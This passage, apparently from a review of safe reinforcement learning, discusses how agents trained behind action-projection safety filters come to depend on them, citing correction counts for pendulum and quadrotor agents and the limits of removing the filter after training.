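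The grids had at most 49 cells. The method is not guaranteed to find the best path when obstacles move. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle moving one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of their smaller grid.

### Whether the agent is safe without the filter

An agent whose actions are filtered can earn a high reward without learning to avoid danger. With projection and the naive record, a policy that always proposes +2 near the wall earns the same reward as one that proposes the correct braking. Without the filter, the first policy crashes. The quadrotor policy of Yun and colleagues likewise failed without its projection layer.

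The number of corrections after training gives an idea of how much an agent depends on its filter. In the TD3 experiments with the filter in the environment, the pendulum agent needed almost no corrections even without a penalty, whereas the quadrotor agent needed 194 per episode. A penalty with a weight of 2 reduced this to 46 per episode. Some of these corrections may have been unnecessary, since the filter also rejects some safe actions.

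Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do not consider dependence on the filter a problem if the filter stays on during operation, and they recommend using the penalty to reduce it. Other researchers try to phase the filter out during training. The resulting policy has no hard safety guarantee once the filter is gone, even if it needs no corrections in any test, because the tests cover only the states the agent visited.
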